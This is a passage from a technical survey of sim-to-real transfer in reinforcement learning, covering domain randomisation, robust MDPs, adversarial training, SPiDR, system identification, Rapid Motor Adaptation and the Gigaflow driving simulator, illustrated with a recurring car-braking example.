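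Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, object that automatic domain randomisation spends a large share of training, half in the original implementation, on parameters at the edges of their ranges. Their own method, DORAEMON, chooses the widest distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\pi, \, p} \; \text{entropy}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi, p) \geq \beta$$

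Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\beta$ is the required success rate. Before each widening, the method estimates the success rate on the new distribution by reweighting episodes it already has, so it needs no extra test runs. It limits how far the distribution can move at once and backtracks if the success rate drops too low. A lower $\beta$ sometimes produces a policy that generalises better, because the policy then trains on a wider distribution.

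### When randomisation transfers

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average return over many environments, but the policy then has to work in one. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows when a good average guarantees a good result in that environment. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely environments, one of which matches reality, and that some policy falls short of the best possible return in each of them by at most $C$. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Its shortfalls therefore add up to at most $MC$, and since none of them can be negative, the shortfall in the real environment is at most $MC$.

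With unequal probabilities, the bound is $C/q$, where $q$ is the probability of drawing the real environment in training. Early braking is never more than 10 worse than the best choice, so $C = 10$. If 5% of training roads are slippery, the shortfall on slippery roads is only guaranteed to be at most 200, which is useless when the penalty for a collision is 100. Late braking falls short by 90 on those roads, so the bound allows it. If half the training roads are slippery, the bound drops to 20 and excludes late braking.

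For long tasks, Chen and colleagues found a policy with a small $C$: one that works out which environment it is in and then acts accordingly. This gives a bound on the shortfall over $H$ steps:

$$O\left( D \sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)} \right)$$

$D$ is an upper bound on the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, so the shortfall per step shrinks as the task gets longer. In general, no policy can guarantee growth slower than $\sqrt{H}$.

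The result depends on several conditions:

- The simulator family has to include the real environment, or, if the family is infinite, environments close enough to it that the policy's return barely changes. Training also has to sample them with reasonable probability.
- The policy needs a memory, because it must identify the environment from what has happened so far.
- The agent must be able to recover from any state, which is what a finite $D$ means. Without this, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, which is as bad as possible.

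The braking car does not meet the last condition because it cannot undo a collision. The theorem applies much better to a robot that can retry a failed grip than to a car that has one chance to stop.

Memory helps even in very simple systems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes families of linear systems that no single fixed linear feedback rule can stabilise. A rule that also uses a short window of past measurements can stabilise every system in such a family.

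Sampling environments close to reality gets harder with every added parameter. If a simulator has ten unknown parameters and each has to fall within the right tenth of its range, a random draw succeeds once in ten billion attempts. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes this point in general form and notes that worst-case training avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on how often the real environment is sampled. In practice randomisation does better than these odds, because many parameters barely affect the return and a policy that works for one value also works for nearby values.

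### The robust Bellman equation

Worst-case training has an exact theory, the *robust Markov decision process*. It extends the standard method for solving an ordinary MDP, which computes a value $V(s)$ for each state, the highest expected return from that state onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \, V(s') \right]$$

The best return from $s$ is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

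Now suppose nobody knows $T$ exactly. For each state and action there is a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions, and an imaginary opponent picks the one that hurts the agent most. Let $V(s')$ be the worst-case value of each next state. After action $a$ in state $s$, the opponent wants to make $\sum_{s'} T(s') V(s')$ as small as possible. If its choice here places no restriction on its choices elsewhere, it can do this and still do its worst from $s'$ onwards. The agent then takes the action that leaves it best off:

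$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} T(s') \, V(s') \right]$$

A computer can solve this equation by starting with any guess for $V$, evaluating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges the largest difference between two guesses, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The process converges to a single solution, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 230 rounds reduce the error tenfold.

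The car can use this equation without assuming that a collision is certain. Suppose data show only that late braking fails with a probability between 1% and 15%. The opponent picks 15%, which gives late braking an expected penalty of 15, so the car brakes early for a penalty of 10. If more data narrow the range to between 1% and 8%, the expected penalty of late braking is at most 8, and the car brakes late. The uncertainty set here contains probabilities instead of individual days, so gathering data makes the policy less cautious.

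Sets built from data also carry a guarantee. If the set contains the true transition probabilities with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the policy's real expected return is no lower than the worst case computed in advance. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give this result as an exercise.

### Rectangularity

The derivation assumed that the opponent's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. This assumption is called *rectangularity* because the uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) distinguishes two versions. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for each state-action pair. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state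 may be linked.

Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. Suppose a drone flies 1 km out and 1 km back at an airspeed of 10 m/s, in a steady wind of up to 5 m/s along the route. The drone has a headwind one way and a tailwind the other, so the round trip takes at most 267 seconds. A rectangular opponent can set the wind separately for each leg, so it can create a headwind both ways and make the trip take 400 seconds. Planning for that case would mean carrying extra battery power for a wind pattern that cannot occur if the wind is steady. Road friction is similar, since a road that is dry at one moment is usually still dry a second later.

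Researchers accept this distortion because the worst case is hard to compute without rectangularity. Under rectangularity, the opponent's problem is an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the transition probabilities it chooses. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) reports that most applications rely on rectangularity for this reason.

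The best policy for a general uncertainty set may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best policy is to choose each action with equal probability every time. With memory, the agent can choose at random once, then repeat that action if it led to a reward and switch if it didn't. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case return is about 25 without memory and 49 with it.

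Even with rectangularity, each round requires solving a minimisation problem for every state and action. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this can be too slow for practical use. A robot with cameras has too many states to list, so deep reinforcement learning can only approximate the opponent.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains the policy against a second learning agent, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The adversary might push a walking robot or change the friction under a car. Developers usually train the two in turns, holding the adversary fixed while the policy learns to withstand it, then holding the policy fixed while the adversary searches for new weaknesses.

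The limit on the adversary's strength takes the place of the uncertainty set. The policy learns little from a weak adversary. If the adversary can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, the policy has no way to improve and may learn to do nothing.

The training can also cycle. Suppose the adversary controls the car's road. If the policy brakes late, the adversary learns to choose slippery roads, and the policy then learns to brake early. Early braking incurs a penalty of 10 on every road, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing slippery ones. If it drifts back to dry roads, the policy relearns late braking. Keeping earlier adversaries in the training mix reduces this problem.

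Adversarial training lacks the guarantee that the robust Bellman equation provides, because the adversary may fail to find the worst disturbance. It is still good at finding rare combinations. If a failure requires three parameters to be in the worst tenth of their ranges at once, random sampling produces it about once in 1,000 episodes, whereas an adversary can learn to produce it every time. The random networks in the Rubik's cube project also applied disturbances and needed less compute than an adversary, but they did not learn to target the policy's weaknesses.

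### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms make policies more robust without any opponent. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm, adds a bonus for choosing actions at random. The entropy here is that of the policy's actions, whereas DORAEMON maximises the entropy of the environments. For a single decision with rewards $r(a)$ and a bonus of strength $\tau$, the objective equals a worst case over altered rewards:

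$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) + \tau \, \text{entropy}(\pi) = \min_{\Delta} \sum_a \pi(a) \left[ r(a) + \Delta(a) \right], \qquad \sum_a e^{-\Delta(a)/\tau} \leq 1$$

Under the condition on the right, an opponent must add something to the rewards but can choose which actions get the least. The opponent gives the least to the actions the policy favours, so a policy that always takes the same action gets nothing extra.

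Suppose one lane gives a reward of 10 and another gives 9. An ordinary policy always takes the better lane. With $\tau = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy takes it 73% of the time, which lowers its average reward to 9.7. If roadworks reduce the better lane's reward to 0, the ordinary policy gets 0, while the maximum-entropy policy still averages 2.4.

This equation covers changes in reward, and its link to changes in physics is looser. A policy that has to succeed while its actions are partly random cannot depend on exact timing. Yin and colleagues used this effect to choose among peg-insertion policies by adding noise to the actions. But a car trained with varied brake pressure on a dry road still has no experience of a slippery one.

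### SPiDR: penalising uncertain outcomes

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps domain randomisation for the task and adds caution only where safety is at stake. It gives the policy a reward and a separate safety cost, for example for collisions, and requires the expected cost to stay below a budget $d$. A policy trained with plain randomisation can meet this budget on average in simulation but exceed it in reality, because an acceptable average may include environments with a high safety cost, and the real system may differ from every simulated one.

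SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost. At each step it takes the current state and action, simulates the next step in $n$ differently randomised simulators, and measures how much their predictions disagree:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \text{Var}\left( s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j} \right)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$, such as speed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy must keep the penalised cost within the budget. Training is otherwise unchanged and takes only slightly longer with up to 32 extra simulators.

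The car example shows why disagreement between simulators is a useful signal. Under full braking, the car slows at 7.8 m/s² in a simulator with friction 0.8 and at 2.9 m/s² in one with friction 0.3. After a tenth of a second, the predicted speeds differ by about 0.5 m/s. If the car brakes gently at 2.9 m/s², both simulators predict the same speed and the penalty is zero. SPiDR therefore favours early, gentle braking, whose outcome doesn't depend on the unknown friction.

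As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. It stayed within the safety budget on both, whereas plain randomisation met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's caution did not reduce performance on the race car, where its slower policy avoided the frequent overshooting seen with plain randomisation. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while the robot fell in most trials under RAMU, which uses risk measures from the same family as CVaR and was run with its default settings.

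The researchers also proved that the real cost stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. Nobody can check this condition without data from the real system, so the guarantee depends on a good choice of $\lambda$. The penalty also misses any error that all the simulators share. The fast water model for the robotic fish left out the wake whatever its parameters, so randomised copies of it could all have produced the same wrong prediction.

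### Too cautious or too careless?

Critics say worst-case training is too cautious, and the car example supports this. If 5% of days are slippery, early braking costs twice as much as late braking on average. If only one day in 10,000 is slippery, late braking costs an average of 0.01 per day, while early braking still costs 10. A wider uncertainty set can make the policy even more cautious, and if the set includes icy enough roads, the best worst-case policy is to leave the car parked.

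Developers can avoid some of the excess caution through their choice of the set of environments. If the car's operational design domain excludes icy roads, and something reliably keeps the car off them, ice doesn't belong in the set. Some of the excess caution also comes from rectangularity, as with the drone's two headwinds, rather than from the worst-case objective itself.

Fujinami and colleagues found that whether worst-case design outperforms average-case design depends on how much data there is. They studied linear systems with quadratic costs and compared controllers designed from $N$ experiments. For both methods, the extra cost due to imperfect knowledge falls in proportion to $1/N$. With plenty of data, average-case design achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for worst-case design is looser, roughly as if every unknown parameter mattered as much as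 the most important one. With little data, worst-case design can do better because it can stabilise a system that is known only roughly, whereas a controller designed as if a poor estimate were exact may not. The analysis doesn't extend to neural-network policies, but it suggests starting with worst-case design and relaxing it as measurements accumulate.

The opposite criticism, that average-case training neglects rare conditions, is also correct for this car, which would collide on one day in twenty. No one would accept such a car, which suggests that the collision penalty of 100 is too low. With a penalty of 1,000, late braking would incur 50 on average, and average-case and worst-case training would lead to the same policy. Many disputes about which objective to use are about how heavily to penalize failure.

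Developers can also make slippery roads more common in training than in reality. If 20% of the training roads are slippery, late braking has an average penalty of 20 and early braking becomes the better choice. The policy also gets more practice on slippery roads, which matters because even a suitable objective has little effect if training almost never samples the condition. But the training average then no longer estimates the average on real roads, and developers have to know in advance which rare conditions to give extra weight. Neither the training distribution nor the uncertainty set will include a hazard that nobody thought of.

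If a car doesn't know the grip, the choice of objective determines whether it brakes early or late. The trade-off between average and worst-case performance is smaller if the car can measure the grip first. Suppose a brief test of the brakes adds a penalty of 1 and reveals the grip, so the car can brake late on dry days and early on slippery ones. Its total penalty is then 1 on dry days and 11 on slippery ones, with an average of 1.5. This average is far below that of either fixed policy, and the worst case is only slightly above that of always braking early.

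## Policies that identify their environment and adapt to it

A car that measures the road's grip before it brakes can do better than one that brakes the same way on every road. Developers can measure properties such as brake delay before training, because these belong to the car and change slowly. Grip changes from drive to drive, so the car has to measure it while driving.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

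*System identification* means estimating the parameters of a real system from measurements of its behaviour. Engineers send the machine a series of commands, record its movement and replay the same commands in a simulator. They then search for the parameters $\theta$ that bring the simulated joint positions $q_t$ closest to the recorded ones:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \left\| q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \right\|^2$$

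Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fitted a simulation to each robot using only about 20 seconds of data. They hung a walking robot in the air, because contact with the ground would have added forces they couldn't measure, and swung all its joints back and forth, gradually faster. They replayed the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot with different parameters, kept the copies that moved most like the real one, and tried variations on those. For a robot with 12 joints, the search fits 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on a single GPU.

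The researchers then trained three policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 53 kg, changing only how the simulator modelled the motors. The policy trained without a motor model failed to walk forwards, and a safety crane had to catch the robot. The policy trained with the fitted parameters walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. The third policy did equally well. It was trained with an *actuator network*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a motor responds to commands. But the original version of that network needed about four minutes of data from torque sensors, which many robots lack.

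Training did not randomise motors or masses for any of these policies, but it still varied the ground friction, the terrain and the pushes the robot received. Identification replaced randomisation for the robot's body, which the researchers could measure, but could not replace it for ground the robot had yet to walk on.

Measuring a motor on its own can give misleading results. On another robot, Bjelonic and colleagues found that the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times the value expected from the motor alone, partly because the design files seem to underestimate the leg's inertia. Test benches also tend to run motors at steady speeds, whereas a walking robot's motors constantly speed up and slow down. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on bench data with models fitted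 to a motor's recorded movements. On new recordings, the bench model's average position error was 14.2 milliradians, compared with 7.5 for the best fitted model.

Kovalev and colleagues also ran two policies on a real walking robot, ten times each. The one trained with a fitted motor model walked 46% farther and turned off course 75% less than the one trained with the simulator's default, uncalibrated model. Neither policy was trained on the bench model, so these runs do not show how well such a policy would have walked.

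The fit does not have to be perfect. Yin and colleagues used Bjelonic and colleagues' method to reduce the typical joint error on their robot arm from about 7° to under 2°, which was accurate enough for their peg-insertion policies to work on the real arm.

### Correcting what the simulator leaves out

Identification can't supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the bending of a part it treats as rigid. For such cases, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest training a network to correct the simulator. In the version that Bao and colleagues describe, the network adds a learned correction $g_\phi$ to the next state that the simulator predicts:

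$$s_{t+1}^{\text{real}} \approx s_{t+1}^{\text{sim}} + g_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the command instead of the predicted state. The researchers recorded a humanoid robot performing movements such as kicks and jumps, then trained a second network to adjust each command so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had. For instance, if the real motors are too weak for a jump that the simulated robot can make, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't make it either. The researchers then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator and removed the correction before running the policy on the real robot, since the real motors are already weak.

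The first test of the correction used another simulator in place of the real robot. After one second of replayed movement, the uncorrected simulator was off by 81 mm on average. Adjusting physical parameters reduced this error only to 78 mm, correcting the predicted states reduced it to 68 mm, and correcting the commands reduced it to 38 mm. On the real robot, the method reduced the tracking error from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a movement absent from the correction's training data. The real-robot tests compared the method only with the uncorrected policy, so the evidence that it beats the alternatives comes from simulation.

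Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

### Giving the policy the context

If a sensor or a weather service can report the grip, developers can give it to the policy as an extra input. Such a policy is *context-aware*, while a *context-blind* policy receives only the state. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, proved that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it receives the context. If the best action in some state differs between two contexts, a context-blind policy must still act the same way in both, so it is suboptimal in at least one.

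A context-blind policy loses more when the contexts conflict more strongly. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives an extreme example with two actions and two contexts, where the action that earns the reward in one context earns nothing in the other. Without the context, the policy can only guess. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to reach a target whose position depends on the context. The agent loses little if the possible target areas overlap, because it can head for the overlap, but if they are far apart it has to visit them one after another. The braking car is closer to the case with overlapping targets, because early braking is safe on both roads and only wastes time on the dry one.

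Benjamins and colleagues tested context-blind policies with CARL, a software library that adds adjustable contexts such as gravity and friction to standard test environments. In one experiment, a cart had to balance poles of 64 different lengths. An agent that trained on all of them without receiving the length as input completed about 40% fewer episodes than agents that each specialised in one length. Its average reward dropped much less noticeably, so the average again obscured many failures. Some of the difference in performance may arise because each specialist had only one length to learn.

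Adding the context to the policy's inputs helped in some environments but not in others. A simulated walker moving through fluids of varying viscosity learned faster and failed less often when it received the viscosity as an input. For a pendulum of varying length, adding the length made no meaningful difference in training. On new lengths, it helped in some cases, but the agent without it did far better over part of the range. In another test on the cart, neither kind of agent performed reliably in conditions outside the training range.

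One possible reason is that a network that receives context and state as one list of numbers has to learn that they play different roles. In the design by Beukman and colleagues, the policy processes the state, while a second network uses the context to set the weights of a small module inside the policy. The context therefore determines how the policy responds to the state. This design generalised better in several environments than a network given a single list, and irrelevant context variables affected it less.

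### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A robot usually can't be told how slippery the ground is or how much its load weighs. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) to infer these properties from the robot's own movements. They used the Unitree A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg, and did all the training in simulation.

In the first stage of training, the simulator provides 17 values that describe the environment: the load's mass and position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, $z_t$. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the robot's state and previous action, and outputs target positions for the joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that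 helps the policy choose its actions.

A real robot has no access to the 17 facts, so the second stage trains another network, the adaptation module $\phi$, to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states $x$ and actions $a$, or half a second of movement:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1}, \, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is possible because a joint's response to a command depends on the conditions. For example, a leg slides further when it pushes off on oil than on concrete. The simulator can calculate the correct $z_t$ at every moment, so this stage is ordinary supervised learning that minimises the squared difference between $\hat{z}_t$ and $z_t$.

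Kumar and colleagues trained the module on movements recorded while the policy ran with the module's own estimates, which were poor at first. If the policy had used the correct $z_t$ instead, the recordings would have contained only competent walking, and the module would not have been trained to estimate the conditions while the robot stumbles.

On the real robot, only the policy and the adaptation module run, both with fixed weights. The policy acts 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate about 10 times a second. The researchers also tried a single network that received the whole history directly, but it produced an unnatural gait in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the robot's small computer.

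In simulated tests, the researchers redrew the conditions about once a second on average, from ranges slightly wider than those in training.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to be robust to all conditions | 62.4% |
| Policy given estimates of the 17 facts | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

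The method came within three percentage points of a policy that received the true values. Estimating the 17 facts directly worked worse than training one robust policy without any estimation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some facts can't be told apart because they have the same effect on the robot's movement. Their method estimates eight numbers instead, which avoids this problem because the numbers only have to lead to the right action.

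When the real robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet, the module's estimate changed as the feet began to slip. The change persisted after the robot recovered its rhythm, so the estimate still reflected the slippery surface.

### Why memory can help even when everything is visible

Memory helps a policy whose sensors can't measure the road's grip. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a policy may need memory even when the observation contains all the relevant information. A camera image might show clearly that a road is icy, but a policy trained on only a few hundred roads may misread a surface it has never encountered.

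After training on finitely many environments, many different decision processes remain consistent with the data. Ghosh and colleagues treat the new environment as a random draw from these. The agent can observe the state but not which process was drawn, so the problem is partially observable. They call it an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge and POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. The expected return in the new environment is

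$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[ J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of each process $\mathcal{M}$ given that data. This holds only if the probabilities assumed before training were right, which nobody can check for a real road.

One of their experiments turned image classification into a game in which the agent keeps guessing what a picture shows until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. In training, the agent can learn every picture's label, so the best policy is to always give that label. When a standard algorithm's policy misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. If an agent is 70% sure that a picture shows a coat and otherwise thinks it is a shirt, always guessing "coat" fails forever in 30% of cases.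 An agent with memory can switch to "shirt" after one failure, and loses 0.3 points on average. The best policy without memory chooses at random each time, guessing "coat" about 60% of the time, and loses about 0.9 points on average.

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a practical method, LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The combined policy has no memory, but it can still choose any action that at least one of the policies favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below the untrained policy's during training, while LEEP's did not.

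### The test brake

The car can find out the grip with the brief test of its brakes from the previous section, which costs 1 and lets it brake late on dry roads and early on slippery ones. With 5% of days slippery, this beats both fixed policies and costs only 1 more than knowing the grip in advance:

| | Dry day | Slippery day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake late | 0 | 100 | 5 |
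| Always brake early | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test, then choose | 1 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Grip known in advance | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

The test is worth making if its penalty is less than 4.5, which is how much worse always braking late does on average than knowing the grip in advance. With a penalty of 1, testing does better than both fixed policies when between about 1.1% and 90% of days are slippery.

A car that knows the road's condition should brake late if the road is dry and early if it is slippery, without first testing the grip. Testing is the best choice only when the condition is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, more generally, the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment it could be in.

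A policy that receives the true grip during training, as in the first stage of Rapid Motor Adaptation, gains nothing from testing the grip, so it won't learn to do so. That matters little for a walking robot, because every step tests the ground. A coasting car gets no such information, so its policy has to train with the grip hidden and with a memory to store the result of a test.

The test braking also has to be hard enough. With friction 0.3, the tyres can slow the car at up to 2.9 m/s². If the commanded deceleration is 2 m/s², the car slows by the same amount on both roads, so its speed can't be used to tell them apart. If it is 4 m/s², about half of full braking on a dry road, the car slows noticeably less on the slippery one.

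The test cannot prevent a collision if it comes too late. At 15 m/s, the car needs 38.2 m to stop on the slippery road. If it first tests its brakes 30 m before the lorry, it detects the poor grip but still hits the lorry at about 7 m/s, even if it keeps braking as hard as the tyres allow.

The test can also be wrong. If it mistakes a slippery road for a dry one 10% of the time, the average penalty rises only from 1.5 to 1.95, but the car now crashes on one day in 200. False alarms on dry roads only waste time. After a "dry" reading, the probability that the road is slippery is still about 0.5%. Whether the car should then brake late depends on the penalty for a collision. If that penalty is 100, late braking is better whenever the probability of a slippery road is below 10%. If it is 10,000, the limit is 0.1%, so the car should brake early whatever the test shows, which makes the test pointless.

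Even a correct reading can go out of date. The road may be dry where the car tests it and icy in the shade just before the lorry. Biedenkapp notes that such conditions often stay constant for a while and then change suddenly, as when a robot steps off a pavement onto grass. The A1 robot can update its estimate within a fraction of a second and usually recover. A car that has already decided to brake late may discover the ice only 15 m from the lorry, in which case it hits the lorry at up to 11.7 m/s. The car can guard against this by treating a reading as valid only for the stretch of road where it made the test, and by keeping a longer distance where the surface may change.

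### Updating the weights after deployment

A frozen policy can only choose among behaviours it learned in training. If a robot's leg is damaged in a way the simulator never included, the policy may have no suitable behaviour to switch to, however well it identifies the problem. Continued training could teach it one, but training in the real world is slow and can be dangerous.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot without experience of rocky ground would fall often, so collecting even three to five minutes of walking data there may be impractical. In simulation, they compared a method that kept the policy's weights fixed and tuned only the eight context numbers by trial and error. It used 40,000 steps, nearly seven minutes of walking, and succeeded in only 41.7% of episodes because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt. The car would have to collide at least once to learn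 from reward that late braking fails on ice.

*Self-supervised adaptation* needs no rewards or risky trials. Developers give the network an extra task whose answer the system can check, such as working out from two successive camera images which action the policy took between them. Because the system records that action, it can keep training the image-processing layers on this task after deployment. This can help when rain on the lens or a new camera changes how the road looks. It is less suited to a change in grip, because the extra task does not reward the car for braking earlier. The network may also get better at the extra task while its driving gets worse.

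Any continued training can cause forgetting. The same weights produce the policy's behaviour in all conditions, so adjusting them for one condition can worsen its behaviour in another. A car that trains on its own recent drives through a dry summer gets no examples of slippery roads, and late braking has the higher return on every road it drives on. By the first frost, it may have stopped testing its brakes. Mixing older or simulated drives on slippery roads into the training data reduces this risk, but only for the conditions the developers include.

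Weight updates also mean that the policy in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Rapid Motor Adaptation changes its behaviour too, but the same history of states and actions always leads to the same action, so engineers can replay an incident and get the same response. If each car in a fleet updates itself, their weights soon differ, and engineers can learn little about the other cars by testing one.

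Developers can avoid much of this by updating the policy away from the machine. They collect recordings from the fleet, retrain in simulation, repeat the tests and then release the same weights to every car. This is slower than learning on the road, and until the next release a car has to handle unfamiliar hazards with its old policy, by slowing down or asking a human driver for help.

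## Autonomous driving

Besides changes in grip, a car must handle junctions of different shapes, failed traffic lights, and other drivers who react to what it does. Researchers have tried to make cars recognise unfamiliar scenes and act cautiously in them. More recently, they have trained policies on a large number of simulated scenes so that fewer are unfamiliar.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

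*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) took the first approach. Its method, *robust imitative planning*, uses imitation learning, so its networks learn from recordings of an expert driver, without a reward. Its way of handling uncertainty resembles the worst-case training described earlier and would work equally well with other kinds of learned planner.

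The method trains several networks, each on a different random sample of the recordings. Network $k$ learns to estimate $q_k(y \mid x)$, how likely the expert would be to follow path $y$ in scene $x$. In a new scene, the planner scores possible paths with every network and picks the one whose lowest score is highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \, \min_k \, \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

A further term favours paths that lead towards the destination.

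Suppose the car has never encountered a roundabout. Three networks score the path straight over the central island −1, −9 and −8, and the path around it −3, −4 and −3. A planner using only the first network would drive over the island. The worst-case planner compares each path's lowest score, −9 and −4, and goes around. A milder version of the method compares the averages, −6 and −3.3, and in this case also goes around.

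The planner also calculates the variance of the networks' scores for the chosen path. In familiar scenes, the networks have learned from similar examples, so their scores are usually close. Training doesn't ensure this in unfamiliar scenes, so a high variance suggests that the scene is new. When the variance is high, an adaptive version called AdaRIP gets a path from an expert, follows it and trains on it.

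To test this, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the simulator CARLA. Every method learned from a rule-based autopilot in one town and then drove on road layouts that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of drives that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
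| Several networks, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Several networks, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The method helped on all three layouts but still failed on most roundabouts. It clearly reduced accidents and violations per kilometre only on the hills, and the differences on the other layouts were within the margin of error. Results on an older benchmark, CARLA's standard test, had made new layouts look easier than they were. The single-network method and another earlier method had completed nearly all drives in that test, which uses a second town but includes similar roads, yet neither completed more than 20% on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

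In 50 scenes that led to a crash, disagreement between the networks, measured as variance, also helped to predict the crash four seconds ahead, whereas the single network's own score did not. Like SPiDR's penalty, however, the variance misses any mistake that all the networks share.

AdaRIP's success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. But the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which responds instantly. A person in the driver's seat would need time to look up and understand the scene. The researchers also warn that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and can forget earlier skills as it learns.

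Filos and colleagues considered domain randomisation impractical for driving because a simulator would have to cover every situation the car might meet. Within five years, a much faster simulator made a serious attempt possible.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple made their simulator, Gigaflow, fast mostly by leaving out images. Gigaflow represents traffic as rectangles moving on a road map. The policy receives the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with points on the lanes and road edges, stop lines, and the state of the traffic lights. This takes so little computation that Gigaflow can run 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users.

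A single network controls all road users. At the start of each episode, each road user gets a random destination and a random body size, from a pedestrian to a 7-metre vehicle. Its throttle and steering respond up to 20% more weakly or up to 25% more strongly than normal. It also gets its own reward weights for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, comfort and lane keeping.

The collision penalty shows the effect of these weights. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, gives the reward

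$$-(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where each driver's $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, the most reckless drivers lose 1 point, no more than they earn by reaching a waypoint, while the most careful lose 4. Other weights produce drivers who run red lights, and a rare few who drive against the traffic.

The network receives its own driver's reward weights as an input, which is called *reward conditioning*. This lets it learn every driving style at once, and developers can later select a cautious style without retraining. The network does not receive the other drivers' weights or destinations, so it can't predict with certainty whether an approaching car will give way.

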